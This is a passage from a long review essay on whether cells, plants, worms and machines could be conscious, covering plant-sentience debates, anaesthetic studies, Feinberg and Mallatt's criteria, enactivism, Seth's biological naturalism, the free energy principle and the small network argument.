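If every cell feels, it is also puzzling that a person seems to have one stream of experience rather than trillions. Reber suggests that when nervous systems evolved, the body's other cells handed over some of their consciousness but kept some of their own. Mallatt and colleagues doubt that anyone could test this. They add that brain injuries reduce a person's consciousness, but losing other body cells does not. This is good evidence that a person's experience depends on the brain, but weaker evidence that liver cells feel nothing, because a liver cell could have experiences that never contributed to the person's. However, this defense also removes one of the few ways to check the theory.

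The theory would not show that plants as wholes have experiences, because each cell in an oak could have experiences without the oak having any. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* treats experience in cells and experience in whole plants as separate questions, and asks under what conditions the activity of many cells adds up to a unified whole.

### Does the behaviour require experience?

Reber and colleagues describe bacterial chemotaxis as memory, navigation and decision-making. Robinson and colleagues agree that bacteria compare the present with the recent past and can choose a direction when signals conflict. But a few chemical reactions and a fairly simple set of equations account for all of this, which Robinson and colleagues say leaves "no place for consciousness". That conclusion is too strong because, as Chalmers argued when he discussed the thermostat, a complete account of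 a brain might also mention only physical processes. Still, since the equations explain the bacterium's behaviour without assuming experience, the behaviour is not evidence of experience.

Some bacteria also prepare for a change before it happens. For example, a shift in temperature can trigger a response suited to a change in oxygen. Robinson and colleagues explain that when two changes often occur together, natural selection favours mutations that link the responses to them. The species acquires the link over many generations, and no single bacterium learns it.

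Maze-running also has a simple explanation. Tweedy and colleagues studied amoebas and human cancer cells that found their way around corners and through mazes to a source of attractant. The cells broke down the attractant around them, which lowered its concentration ahead, and followed the altered gradient. The little attractant in a dead end soon runs out, but the branch that leads to the source keeps supplying more, so the cells end up on the right path without any knowledge of the maze.

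In 2019 the plant biologist Lincoln Taiz and colleagues argued that plants neither have consciousness nor need it, because natural selection and environmental factors determine their adaptive behaviour. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that plant behaviour is too flexible for that description. *Animal Sentience* published their 2023 paper with 30 commentaries, and Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues answered that this was a false choice, because an organism can be neither hardwired nor sentient. The awning that learns to fold in a gust of wind, for example, changes its response because of past events, but few people would say that it feels the wind.

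In *Cognition is not evidence of sentience* (2023), the plant biologist Tom Bennett is undecided about whether plants have cognition, but he rejects the argument for their sentience, which he summarises as "because X exists, we cannot rule out that Y exists". He says plants do anticipate events such as starvation, but may do so through hardwired responses to cues that predict them. The way plants ration starch until dawn fits this description, since it requires only a clock and a measure of the starch.

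In their answer to the commentaries, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo warn against double standards for plants and animals. The warning is reasonable, because people infer the experiences of animals from behaviour too. But a single standard does not favour plants at present. Human skin thickens where a tool rubs it, and nobody treats this flexible and useful growth as a sign that the skin feels. For pain in animals, Draguhn, Mallatt and Robinson (2020), in *Anesthetics and plants*, list more specific evidence:

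- An animal learns new strategies to avoid something harmful.
- It avoids a place where it was once hurt.
- It rubs or guards a wound.
- It gives itself a painkiller when it has the chance.

Cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, and many arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crabs, show such behaviour. Nobody has shown that plants can learn by operant conditioning or learn to avoid a place.

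Mallatt and colleagues also distinguish following a stimulus from planning. In an experiment by Tarsitano and Jackson, a hunting spider on top of a cylinder could see two perches, one of which held prey. To reach either, it had to climb down to the ground, where it could no longer see the prey, and choose between two winding paths. The prey was inside clear plastic, so there was no scent to follow. The spiders had never encountered the apparatus, yet they usually chose the correct path two to four times as often as the wrong one.

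Mallatt and colleagues regard this as conscious behaviour and say that plants have only ever followed a trail of stimuli. One of Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's examples doesn't fit that description well. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a mallow, turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and they keep doing so for several days without any sun to track. A clock and a stored direction could produce this movement, so it is much simpler than the spider's planning. But planning doesn't prove experience either, since a car's navigation device plans routes through streets it cannot sense.

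### Nerves and phloem

The comparison between phloem and nerves can be tested more directly. According to Mallatt and colleagues, action potentials travel through plants at 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second and through animal nerves at 0.5 to 100. *Potassium extrusion by plant cells* adds that only a few seed plants seem able to transmit them. Wounds cause a different electrical signal, which moves at about a millimetre per second, fades with distance and can last for more than five minutes. A plant may need ten minutes to several hours before it can produce another. It therefore cannot signal a worse injury by repeating the signal faster, as a nerve can.

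Slowness alone would not rule out experience, since a slow organism might have slow experiences. The difference in how the signals connect is more important. In a human brain, regions that process information send signals back and forth, and many researchers think that consciousness depends on this exchange. Mallatt and colleagues say that nobody has detected such two-way electrical signalling in plants, although it is common in brains. (Plants do regulate themselves by feedback, as when starch controls its own breakdown, but that is a different arrangement.)

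Critics also question where supporters have looked for something like a brain in plants. Baluška and others proposed a "command centre" near the tip of the root. In a maize root, growth pushes all the cells out of this zone about every 4.7 hours, which would make it hard to maintain a stable network there. Other supporters point to cross-links between strands of phloem, but young seedlings lack these links and still show many of the behaviours that supporters attribute to consciousness.

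Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply that nobody knows which biological features consciousness requires, so excluding plants because they have no brain assumes what the critics need to prove. Maher makes a related complaint about definitions that start from the human case. Robinson and colleagues answer that humans are the only organisms whose consciousness anyone knows directly, so research has to start from them. To limit the resulting bias, they suggest looking for markers of the most basic kind of human experience and leaving out advanced abilities such as thinking about oneself.

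In a commentary on the 2023 paper, Dołęga, Siekierski and Cleeremans avoid most of this dispute. They argue that supporters of plant sentience should show more than behaviour resembling that of sentient animals. Supporters should also identify mechanisms in plants that perform the same functions as those behind animal sentience, whatever they are made of. Such a mechanism might combine information about the organism's own state and movements with memory and information about its surroundings. Dołęga and colleagues find no clear evidence of this in plants. A plant could in principle meet their standard without neurons, and the discovery of two-way signalling that combined such information would be a start.

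### What can anaesthetics show?

Charles Darwin found that ether and chloroform stop the movements of the sundew and the Venus flytrap, and the French physiologist Claude Bernard found that ether does the same to *Mimosa*. In all three plants, the movement returns after the vapour clears. *Touch, light, wounding* (Pavlovič, 2024) reviews this work and its revival, which began in 2018 when Ken Yokawa and colleagues found that ether blocks action potentials in the flytrap.

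In *Ether anesthetics prevents touch-induced trigger hair calcium-electrical signals excite the Venus flytrap* (2022), Scherzer, Huang and colleagues used flytraps with a built-in calcium indicator to locate the block more precisely. When they bent a hair under ether, calcium still rose at the base of the hair, so the plant had detected the touch, but the signal did not spread into the trap. Pavlovič describes a similar result in *Arabidopsis*. Under ether, a wounded leaf still responded at about a quarter of the normal strength, but the other leaves did not prepare their defences.

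Baluška and Yokawa (2021), in *Anaesthetics and plants*, note that anaesthetics also block action potentials in animals, and suggest that plants, like humans, might lose awareness under anaesthesia. Draguhn and colleagues object that anaesthetics interfere with ion channels, membranes and other parts of cells in nearly every organism, which is enough to explain what happens in plants. They argue that anaesthetics remove consciousness through a different effect, by disrupting the coordination between groups of neurons in animals with complex brains.

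Anaesthetics even affect isolated molecules. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb tested them on luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow, with no cell membrane present. Stronger anaesthetics had a stronger effect on the enzyme. Since an enzyme in a test tube presumably has no awareness, a response to anaesthetics does not by itself show that something is aware.

Baluška and Yokawa accept that anaesthetics act on many molecules, but reply that the drugs stop movement in plants, animals and humans in the same way, by blocking action potentials. Even if this is right, a loss of movement does not show that consciousness has been lost. The muscle relaxants used in surgery paralyse patients without making them unconscious, which is why patients also need an anaesthetic.

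The drugs' effects also differ between humans and plants. Ketamine can make a person unconscious, but it does not stop a flytrap from closing. Lidocaine, which a dentist uses to numb a tooth while the patient stays awake, stops *Mimosa* from folding its leaves. *Effect of the General Anaesthetic Ketamine on Electrical and Ca2+ Signal Propagation* notes that plants lack the sodium channels through which lidocaine works in animals, so the drug must act on something else in plants. Ether affects many plant processes. It disturbs germination and the response to wounds, causes a reaction like heat stress, and, according to *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, stops seedlings from bending toward light.

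Reber and colleagues ask why plants would be sensitive to painkilling compounds if they felt no pain, and suggest that the anaesthetics some plants release when wounded relieve the plants' own stress. Robinson and colleagues answer that plants keep compounds such as morphine and nicotine in separate compartments until an animal breaks the cells, and that the released compounds then act on the animal. Wounded plants also give off ethylene, which has anaesthetic effects, but they use it as a hormone throughout their lives. Draguhn and colleagues still think the idea of self-relief may deserve some experiments.

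Anaesthetics therefore help researchers find out which signals a plant's response depends on. They cannot show by themselves that a plant has lost awareness, because researchers have no separate evidence that it was aware before. Doctors have such evidence for human patients, who can describe what they experienced before an operation and what they remember of it.

### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

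The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt have proposed criteria for deciding which organisms are conscious. They consider two aspects of basic experience separately: perceiving the world and feeling that things are good or bad.

For perception, Feinberg and Mallatt look for detailed maps in the nervous system. In human vision, neighbouring points on the retina send signals to neighbouring points in the brain, so each stage preserves the layout of the scene. Touch has a similar map of the body's surface. Signals pass through a series of neurons to the highest levels, where the brain combines the maps from different senses. A simple reflex doesn't need this series. Feinberg and Mallatt assume that an animal experiences the combined maps, reasoning that a brain would hardly spend energy building them unless it used them to guide movement and action.

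However, using a map may be different from experiencing it. Some robot vacuum cleaners build a map of a room from their sensors and use it to clean the floor. Feinberg and Mallatt can exclude the robot because its map is not in a nervous system, but then their argument depends on the neurons rather than the map, and they need a reason to think that neurons matter.

Mallatt and colleagues look for learning from reward and punishment as evidence of good and bad feelings, because in humans reward and punishment go with pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The animal has to learn a completely new behaviour that involves its whole body, as a rat does when it learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. They regard this as double evidence of feeling, because the food first attracts the rat and the memory of it later motivates the rat to act. Simple operant learning is not enough, because a rat's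 spinal cord can learn to keep a leg raised without help from the brain.

According to Mallatt and colleagues, the same animals pass both tests: all vertebrates, all arthropods and the cephalopods. The last common ancestor of these groups had no brain, so on this view consciousness evolved at least three times. Draguhn and colleagues mention a stricter position, that pain requires a cerebral cortex like that of mammals, which would mean fish and birds feel no pain. Most researchers reject this position, partly because different structures can evolve to serve the same function.

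### Unlimited associative learning

The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for a single ability that would show that a lineage had evolved minimal consciousness. They start from features that many theories connect with consciousness, such as unified perception, selective attention, memory that lasts beyond the moment, and a distinction between oneself and the world. They argue that one kind of learning needs all of these to work together. They call it unlimited associative learning, because the range of things an animal can learn in this way is open-ended. It has several components:

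- **Compound stimuli.** The animal can learn about a combination as such, for example that a red square means food although other red things and other squares do not.
- **New stimuli and actions.** It can learn about things that evolution has not prepared it for, and can learn movements outside its built-in repertoire.
- **Learning across a gap.** It can connect a cue with a result that comes only after the cue has ended.
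- **Second-order learning.** It can build on what it has learned. If a light has come to predict food and a tone then comes before the light, the animal responds to the tone, although the tone never came before food.
- **Changing values.** It can quickly revise its response when something good becomes bad, as when a food it used to seek makes it ill.

The awning has none of these abilities. Ginsburg and Jablonka find unlimited associative learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods (such as honeybees) and some cephalopods. Feinberg and Mallatt chose the same three groups but include all arthropods. Mallatt and colleagues say they agree with Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory.

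### A worm and a plant

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. It uses taste, smell, touch and moisture to find patches of bacteria in the soil, and if it loses the trail, it searches thoroughly in a regular pattern. It can also learn to approach or avoid a smell or salt it has met along with food or hunger. Mallatt and colleagues treat the worm as the standard example of an animal without consciousness. They compare its search to the winding movements a climbing plant uses to find a support.

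| Requirement | *C. elegans* | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| Several levels of neural processing | Has neurons, but short routes from sensing to movement | No neurons |
| Detailed maps from several senses | None known | None known |
| Learning a new whole-body action for a reward | Not among the groups that Feinberg and Mallatt say can do this | Not shown |
| Unlimited associative learning | Simple associations, but not the full set of abilities | Even simple associations are in dispute |

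These criteria require more than a nervous system. The worm has neurons, synapses and some ability to learn, but it still does not qualify. Both proposals concern what a nervous system does rather than how many neurons it has, although a small one may be unable to do what they require.

The evidence against experience differs in strength between the worm and the plant. Biologists have mapped the worm's entire nervous system, so they can say with some confidence that it contains no elaborate sensory maps. Claims about the limits of its learning are less secure, because a new experiment could reveal an ability that earlier ones missed. Researchers understand electrical signalling much less well in plants than in animals, as Mallatt and colleagues acknowledge. But supporters of plant experience would still need to find both the learning and a mechanism that could support experience.

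### Do the criteria identify what consciousness needs?

Feinberg and Mallatt call their starting points assumptions, and they support the choice mainly by pointing out that two separate tests lead to the same three groups. But the tests may agree because a large brain that guides a mobile body is likely both to map its surroundings and to learn new actions, whether or not either ability is related to experience.

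The learning test may also favour animals that move. Mallatt and colleagues say that their criteria have little to do with mobility itself. Yet a plant cannot walk to a lever, so a fair test would have to reward it for growing in a new way. An experimenter might give a vine extra light whenever it coiled opposite to its usual direction. A vine that learned this would still have shown only a narrow kind of operant learning, like the rat's spinal cord, but a range of such tests could show whether plants can do more.

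Studying humans can help improve the criteria, because the same person can process some information consciously and some unconsciously. If people can do a task only when they are aware of the relevant information, success at that task is better evidence of experience than an ability that conscious animals happen to have. Learning across a time gap is a candidate, although psychologists still disagree about how much people can learn without awareness. Even if a task reliably required awareness in people, another organism or a computer program might do it by a different method. Standard computer models of conditioning, for example, already show second-order learning.

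The two proposals also differ in what they conclude about organisms that don't meet their criteria. Ginsburg and Jablonka treat unlimited associative learning as a positive marker, so an animal that has it is probably conscious, but one that lacks it may be conscious too. Feinberg and Mallatt use their criteria to exclude organisms as well as to include them, so they also have to show that experience is absent wherever the maps and the new learning are absent. Their evidence shows at most that these features accompany experience in animals that people already believe to be conscious.

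In his commentary on the 2023 paper, the neuroscientist Yoram Gutfreund concludes that the scientific method cannot determine which organisms or systems are sentient. Experiments can still rebut particular arguments for sentience, as the work on mazes and anaesthetics has done. But without a theory of what experience requires, a worm's failure to learn something new is only weak evidence about what it feels.

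## Does being alive make a difference that a machine lacks?

Feedback alone does not distinguish a bacterium from a heated room, because the same equation describes both. If there is a difference in kind, the best candidate is that the bacterium is alive. A factory builds a thermostat, a power company supplies its electricity, and a householder chooses its set point. If the thermostat stops regulating the temperature, the room gets cold but the device is unharmed. A bacterium makes its own regulating enzymes, finds its own fuel, and falls apart if it stops regulating itself.

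Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. The bacterium did not choose its set points either, since natural selection fixed them over many generations. *E. coli* that cannot perform chemotaxis also grows well in a stirred flask of nutrients, so a cell can survive the loss of one control system. The contrast is clearest for the cell as a whole. A thermostat can lie in a drawer for ten years and work when someone connects it, but an active cell that stops making and repairing its parts soon has nothing left to regulate. (Frozen cells and dormant spores can wait too, but only by suspending nearly all their activity.)

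### Self-production and a stake in survival

Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis by two conditions, which the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo calls self-production and self-distinction. A network of processes produces itself if the processes keep regenerating the network. It distinguishes itself if it forms a unit with a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting chemicals together so that the reactions can continue. A car factory is not autopoietic, because the processes in it produce cars rather than regenerate the factory.

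Later researchers found these conditions too broad. Thompson describes artificial systems in which a membrane speeds up the production of more membrane, with no network of reactions inside. The resulting bubble produces itself and separates itself from the surrounding water, but it has no metabolism and doesn't change what it does when its environment becomes unfavorable.

In 2005 Di Paolo therefore added another condition, adaptivity. An adaptive system registers whether it is moving toward or away from the point where it would fall apart, and changes its behaviour accordingly. A bacterium that swims away from a toxin before the toxin can kill it is adaptive. On the revised theory, a system is alive if and only if it is autopoietic and adaptive.

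Living systems are also precarious, meaning their processes run down outside the network that supports them. Once removed from a cell, the enzyme CheR eventually breaks down and nothing replaces it. By contrast, a thermostat's metal strip lasts about as long outside the thermostat as inside.

Thompson belongs to a school called enactivism, which holds that life and mind share the same basic organisation. Enactivists conclude from these features that an organism has a stake in what happens to it. Sugar in a dish of water is neither good nor bad until something in the dish needs it. What a bacterium encounters is good or bad for it depending on whether it helps the bacterium stay alive, and enactivists call behaviour guided by this standard "sense-making". A room at 15 degrees, by contrast, is bad for the people in it but makes no difference to the thermostat.

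In the 1960s, the philosopher Hans Jonas had made the stronger claim that metabolism gives even a single cell a "concern" for its own continuation, and with it a subjective point of view. By "concern" he meant a way of existing, not a separate mental state. Thompson points out that Jonas never explained why a system that produces and regulates itself should also feel anything.

### From a stake to a feeling

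Thompson sets out the argument that an enactivist would need in order to show that all life is sentient. In slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Call a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another and would run down without the network they form. If an autonomous system also regulates itself to stay within its limits, it responds to events as good or bad for it, which is sense-making.
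2. A living cell is the simplest molecular system of this kind.
3. Sense-making involves feeling attracted to some things and repelled by others.
4. So nothing can engage in sense-making without such feelings.
5. So every living thing feels.

Thompson accepts the claims about autonomy and living cells as working principles of enactivism, but doubts that sense-making involves feeling. People's purposes usually come with feelings of attraction or repulsion, but he finds nothing in the concept of sense-making that requires such feelings. Biologists can also explain what bacteria do without referring to feelings, as they do with the equations for chemotaxis.

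Earlier writers left the same gap. In a discussion with the Dalai Lama in 1987, Varela described an amoeba as sentient in the sense that it distinguishes what it "likes" from what it doesn't, but denied that it was conscious of pain or pleasure. The biologist Lynn Margulis and Dorion Sagan wrote in 1995 that every autopoietic cell is conscious, because consciousness in the simplest sense is awareness of the outside world. Thompson replies that if "awareness" means only responsiveness, whether cells feel remains an open question. If it means feeling, Margulis and Sagan have stated their conviction without arguing for it.

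The argument may also apply too widely. Immune systems and insect colonies may count as autonomous systems, yet few people think that a beehive feels anything beyond what its bees feel. Thompson concludes that if all life is sentient, some principle beyond autonomy and sense-making must explain why.

Thompson also considers an argument that does not depend on explaining behaviour. Jonas held that "life can be known only by life". Physics describes a bacterium as a collection of molecules, and on this view people can recognise it as a single, purposeful being only because they know what being alive is like. Since feeling is part of what they know, the argument goes, they are entitled to attribute feeling to the bacterium too. Thompson admits that this is not a scientific argument and leaves the scientific questions about bacteria unanswered. A simpler objection is that needing an experience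 to recognise a behaviour does not show that the experience is behind it. For example, a person may need to have felt pain to recognise a wince, but an actor can wince without being in pain.

None of this shows that bacteria feel nothing. Ginsburg and Jablonka point out that people and animals do many of the things bacteria do, such as evaluating a stimulus, without being conscious of it. Thompson answers that when people adjust their posture unconsciously, they do so as creatures whose way of life as a whole is conscious, so we can learn little about bacteria from these adjustments. He would also let researchers assume that life is sentient if the assumption leads to new models and experiments. To pass that test, the assumption would have to predict something about cells that biologists would not otherwise have looked for.

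### Seth's biological naturalism

The British neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a more limited claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He proposes that only living systems are conscious but, unlike biopsychism, does not claim that all of them are, so his view does not require bacteria to feel. He calls it biological naturalism, a term he takes from Searle and uses in a slightly different sense. Seth does not require life to be carbon-based.

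Seth's argument begins with perception. He favours a theory called predictive processing, in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they are wrong. What a person sees is the brain's best guess about the causes of those signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, such as those related to blood pressure, but it does so mainly to control the body's state. A prediction can serve as a set point, which the body then acts to bring about. Seth thinks this helps to explain why emotions feel good or bad while sight presents objects in space, since emotions reflect how well the body's regulation is going.

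Single cells also regulate themselves in this way. Neurons have to keep themselves alive as well as pass signals, and Seth cites work suggesting that some of their spontaneous firing prevents a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. Engineers design computers so that the same program can run on different hardware. Seth finds no such clean separation between software and hardware in brains, so he doubts that what matters for consciousness could be transferred to silicon.

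This evidence shows that signalling and self-maintenance are closely connected in neurons, but not that experience depends on the connection. A bird's flight muscles also produce much of its heat, and nobody could separate the two functions in a living bird, but an aeroplane flies without body heat. Seth needs a reason to think that experience, unlike flight, requires living material.

One reason Seth gives is that a simulation often lacks the properties of what it simulates. A computer model of a rainstorm makes nothing wet, and a model of digestion breaks down no food. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* replies that a simulated calculator really adds numbers. The comparison therefore supports Seth's view only if consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic, which is the point in dispute.

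Seth also notes that every known conscious system is alive. That is a reason to take his view seriously, but every uncontroversial example also has a nervous system and an evolutionary history, so we cannot tell from this pattern which of these features matters. He says that his case is not conclusive and may be entirely wrong.

He leaves open what separates conscious life from other life. He suggests that a conscious experience brings together many signals from the body and the surroundings to guide regulation and action, and that some forms of life may not need to do this. The biochemist Nick Lane thinks even bacteria do something similar. He proposes that the voltage across a bacterium's membrane reflects the state of the whole cell in relation to its environment, and could be a physical basis for feeling.

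### The free energy principle

Seth connects perception with self-maintenance through the free energy principle, a mathematical framework associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It starts from the fact that living things stay within a narrow range of states. Human bodies, for example, are nearly always close to 37 degrees. The framework calls a state surprising if it is improbable for a system of that kind, whether or not anyone feels surprised:

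surprise = −ln p

Here p is the probability of the state and ln is the natural logarithm, so a less probable state has a higher surprise. Suppose that body temperatures follow a bell curve centred on 37 degrees, with a standard deviation of half a degree. At x degrees, surprise exceeds its minimum by 2(x − 37)², which is 2 units at 38 degrees and 8 at 39. An organism that stays alive keeps its surprise low on average.

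An organism cannot measure surprise directly, because it would have to account for every possible cause of its sensory signals. Free energy is a substitute that is never lower than surprise and depends only on the signals and the organism's internal model of what causes them. Under certain assumptions, reducing free energy amounts to reducing prediction errors. The organism can do this by revising its predictions or by acting to make them come true, as a body does when it shivers to get back to 37 degrees. A cell that keeps its chemistry steady and a brain that perceives the world would then both be reducing free energy.

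A common objection is that the description fits too many things. It also fits the heated room. If we represent the room controller's target as a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 1, surprise at temperature T exceeds its minimum by (T − 20)²/2. The excess is 2 units at 18 degrees, and integral feedback reduces it to zero. Language models fit too, because training adjusts them to reduce −ln p for the next piece of text. The LessWrong commenter concludes that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think language models more likely to be conscious, not less.

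Seth can answer that a wrong prediction does not threaten the existence of a language model or a thermostat. He also suggests that the free energy of perception and the chemical free energy that drives metabolism may in some physical sense be the same thing, though he acknowledges that this is disputed. He bases this partly on Landauer's principle, a result in physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase a unit of information, but the principle applies to computers too. The thermostat is excluded because it does not produce itself, and the theory of autopoiesis already made that distinction without the mathematics of surprise.

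The principle may also misdescribe life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports a biological approach to consciousness but thinks Seth is wrong to build it on prediction. He says that prediction may explain perception in complex animals, but that the purpose of action is to get things done, whether or not the results are surprising.

His main example is the male funnel-web spider, which spends most of its life in a den, ambushing passing prey. To mate, it has to leave and face an unpredictable world, because no female will come to it. Staying in the den keeps surprise low but leaves no descendants. Suppose that one wandering male in ten finds a mate and has 100 offspring, while the other nine die. Wandering males then average 10 offspring each, while males that stay in their dens have none, so natural selection favours wandering.

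Seth had replied to an earlier version of this objection by arguing that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. A hungry animal, for example, has to leave a dark room to keep its energy steady. Godfrey-Smith answers that reproduction does not keep anything the same for the spider, which is in good condition in its den. He adds the example of corals that release eggs and sperm into the sea. Good timing matters greatly for fertilisation, but the coral never senses whether fertilisation succeeded, so better timing cannot make its later sensations more predictable.

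Thompson reports a related doubt among enactivists about the free energy account, in which organisms return to a steady pattern of states. They object that organisms and their surroundings can keep changing without settling into such a pattern. A caterpillar that becomes a moth, for example, does not go back to its usual condition.

### A flame, a virus, a synthetic cell and a robot

Autopoiesis and adaptivity are more precise than "self-maintenance", and borderline cases show what each of them excludes.

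| System | Produces its own parts and boundary | Acts to stay within its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Partly | No |
| Virus particle | No | No |
| Self-producing bubble | Yes | No |
| Complete synthetic cell | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that recharges and repairs itself | No | Yes |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes |

A candle flame keeps itself going. Its heat vaporises the wax, and the burning vapour supplies more heat and the short-lived reactive molecules that sustain combustion. Like a cell, the flame keeps its shape while its material constantly changes. But it builds no membrane, and its edge is where the vapour meets oxygen. It also cannot avoid a draught that would put it out, whereas a bacterium can swim away from a toxin.

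A virus particle outside a cell has no metabolism and repairs nothing. Inside a cell, it depends on the cell's machinery to make its proteins. But viruses do evolve, and some theories of life give heredity a larger role than Maturana and Varela did. For them, a cell that could never reproduce would still be alive as long as it kept producing itself. The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti included reproduction and stored information among the requirements for life, but he also required metabolism, so a virus does not qualify on his theory either.

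Synthetic cells test whether it matters who made a system. Seth says that biologists have so far modified existing cells rather than making cells from scratch. If a laboratory assembled a cell from purified chemicals, and the cell then fed itself, replaced its parts and avoided toxins, it would meet both conditions for life even though people had built it. The thermostat is therefore excluded because it does not produce itself once it is running, not because a factory built it.

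The hardest case is a robot with energy needs and a body to protect. Seth accepts that it could really regulate itself, though without autopoiesis. Such a robot might find its charger, cool its motors and replace worn joints from a store of spare parts. It would be acting to stay within its limits, but a factory would make the parts. In the preprint *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) hold that adding sensors and motors to a computer does not bring it any closer to consciousness, which they think depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism. They leave open whether an artificial system could have such processes.

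Suppose that the robot mines ore and manufactures every part of itself, including its processors and outer shell. It would then take in matter and energy to produce its own components and boundary. Someone who accepts that life need not be based on carbon would have trouble denying that the robot was alive. It could still be less precarious than a cell, if it could stand switched off for a year without decaying.

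Another preprint, *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026), describes how a system could have something at stake without being alive. Khadangi proposes that a system is a candidate for experience if it is a single continuing physical process that must bear the consequences of its own distinctions and cannot pass them on to a replacement. A robot whose mistakes permanently narrowed its options might pass this test, while one that engineers could restore from a backup after every mistake might fail. Khadangi conjectures that a process that passes would have a minimal form of experience. His experiments on language models measure some of the relevant differences, but he says the results are not evidence that the models are conscious.

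### Life itself, or its organisation?

"Consciousness requires life" can mean that consciousness needs biological complexity, or that it needs to be part of a living system, whatever that implies about organisation. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, a preprint that classifies objections to digital consciousness. A machine with the right organisation could qualify on the first reading, but on the second it might feel nothing even if it had the same organisation as an organism.

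Seth does not choose between these readings. He thinks a property that seems to belong to living material itself might turn out, at a finer scale, to depend on how smaller parts are organised. Life would then still matter, but only because of that organisation, which something non-living could in principle share.

*Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, an online essay, describes two imaginary systems that both learn flexibly, use sophisticated language, cooperate and give up short-term gains for long-term goals. If only one is conscious, and the difference has nothing to do with these abilities, then consciousness plays no important part in psychology. The view that life matters in itself, apart from any role it plays, has this consequence. A defender of the view could accept it, but would give up a common reason for thinking that consciousness evolved because it was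 useful.

Kleiner's commentary on Seth, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, raises a different difficulty for the view that organisation matters. It argues that most of the properties Seth discusses are found only in living things for now. Engineers already build systems that use predictive processing, continuous physical dynamics and robotic bodies. A theory based on such a property will apply to machines once they have it. If its defenders then look for another property that machines still lack, they are merely replacing a difference that has disappeared. *Diverse Intelligence*, another response to Seth, similarly argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered materials make it unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what conscious systems could be made of.

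Kleiner avoids the problem of machines catching up by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single mathematical description captures the organisation that makes all conscious organisms conscious. If that is true, engineers could never produce consciousness by building to such a description. But the definition is seriously weakened by leaving out what being alive contributes, and someone who thought that consciousness came from an immaterial soul could accept it too.

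The similarities that enactivists find between self-producing cells and minds do not by themselves support Seth's claim that only living things are conscious. Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, distinguishes the question of which things are alive or have minds from the question of which properties life and mind share. A philosopher could hold that minds are a richer version of the organisation found in every cell and still accept that something non-living could have a mind.

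General anaesthesia shows that life alone cannot explain consciousness, even in humans. The patient's cells go on producing their own parts and maintaining their membranes, but on the usual view the patient feels nothing until the drug wears off. Life might still be necessary, but the anaesthetic interrupts something else, such as the coordination between groups of neurons. A theory of consciousness has to explain whether that could exist in a system that was not alive.

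## How small a system would satisfy the main theories of consciousness?

Many theories of consciousness identify experience with a particular pattern of signalling between neurons, and nearly all of these patterns can occur in a very small network, sometimes with only two neurons. Anyone who holds that such a pattern is enough for experience must therefore either accept that the small network has experiences or say what it lacks.

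This is the small network argument, which Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) directed at several theories at once in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. For each theory, they described a tiny network that meets the theory's stated conditions but that they assumed is not conscious. They accepted that the mechanisms in these theories matter, but concluded that these mechanisms may be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. They proposed the argument as a benchmark for future theories.

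### From two neurons to nine

According to neuroscientist Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory, signals from the eyes first sweep forward through the brain's visual areas without causing any experience. A person consciously sees something once higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the two interact. Some experiments in humans support this. A second image shown very soon after the first can disrupt the returning signals but not the forward sweep, and the person does not see the first image. But if returning signals are enough for experience, two neurons that excite each other should have experiences too.

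Lamme seems to hold that recurrent processing is enough for experience. *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, includes a table prepared by supporters of five theories, and its entry for Lamme's theory lists recurrent processing as sufficient, without attention or report. The entry also mentions that recurrence in the brain has functions such as grouping visual features into objects. Two recurrently connected neurons don't do this. Lamme could require the grouping as well, but then recurrence alone would no longer be sufficient.

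Other researchers link experience to synchrony, in which groups of neurons fire in step. The shared rhythm is supposed to bind separate features, such as a ball's colour and its movement, into a single perception. Even three connected neurons can fire in step.

In Stephen Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory, neurons compete to interpret an input, and the winners send their interpretation back to the neurons that carried the input. If the interpretation matches the input, the two reinforce each other and settle into a stable state called a resonance. The theory holds that every conscious state is a resonance. Herzog and colleagues count seven neurons in the smallest version: three for the input, three that compete, and one that controls how close the match must be. This small size is a problem only for someone who claims that every resonance is conscious, and Herzog and colleagues note that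 Grossberg does not claim this.

In 1998 Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure of complexity. They thought that consciousness requires a group of neurons that interact much more strongly with one another than with the rest of the brain, and that the group must be able to enter many different states.

Herzog and colleagues meet both conditions with nine neurons, in three clusters of three with very weak links between the clusters. They get a large repertoire by letting each neuron take any of 2^p states, written as strings of p binary digits. With p = 10, each neuron has 1,024 possible states. Within a cluster, the first digit is set by majority rule in 100 milliseconds, the second in 50, the third in 25, and so on, so the total stays below 200 milliseconds however large p is.

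The tenth vote, however, would have to take about 0.2 milliseconds, which is shorter than a single nerve impulse, so the nine units are not realistic neurons. Fast electronic parts could work at that speed. The example shows that the published measure does not exclude small systems, but it does not show that nine brain cells could meet it.

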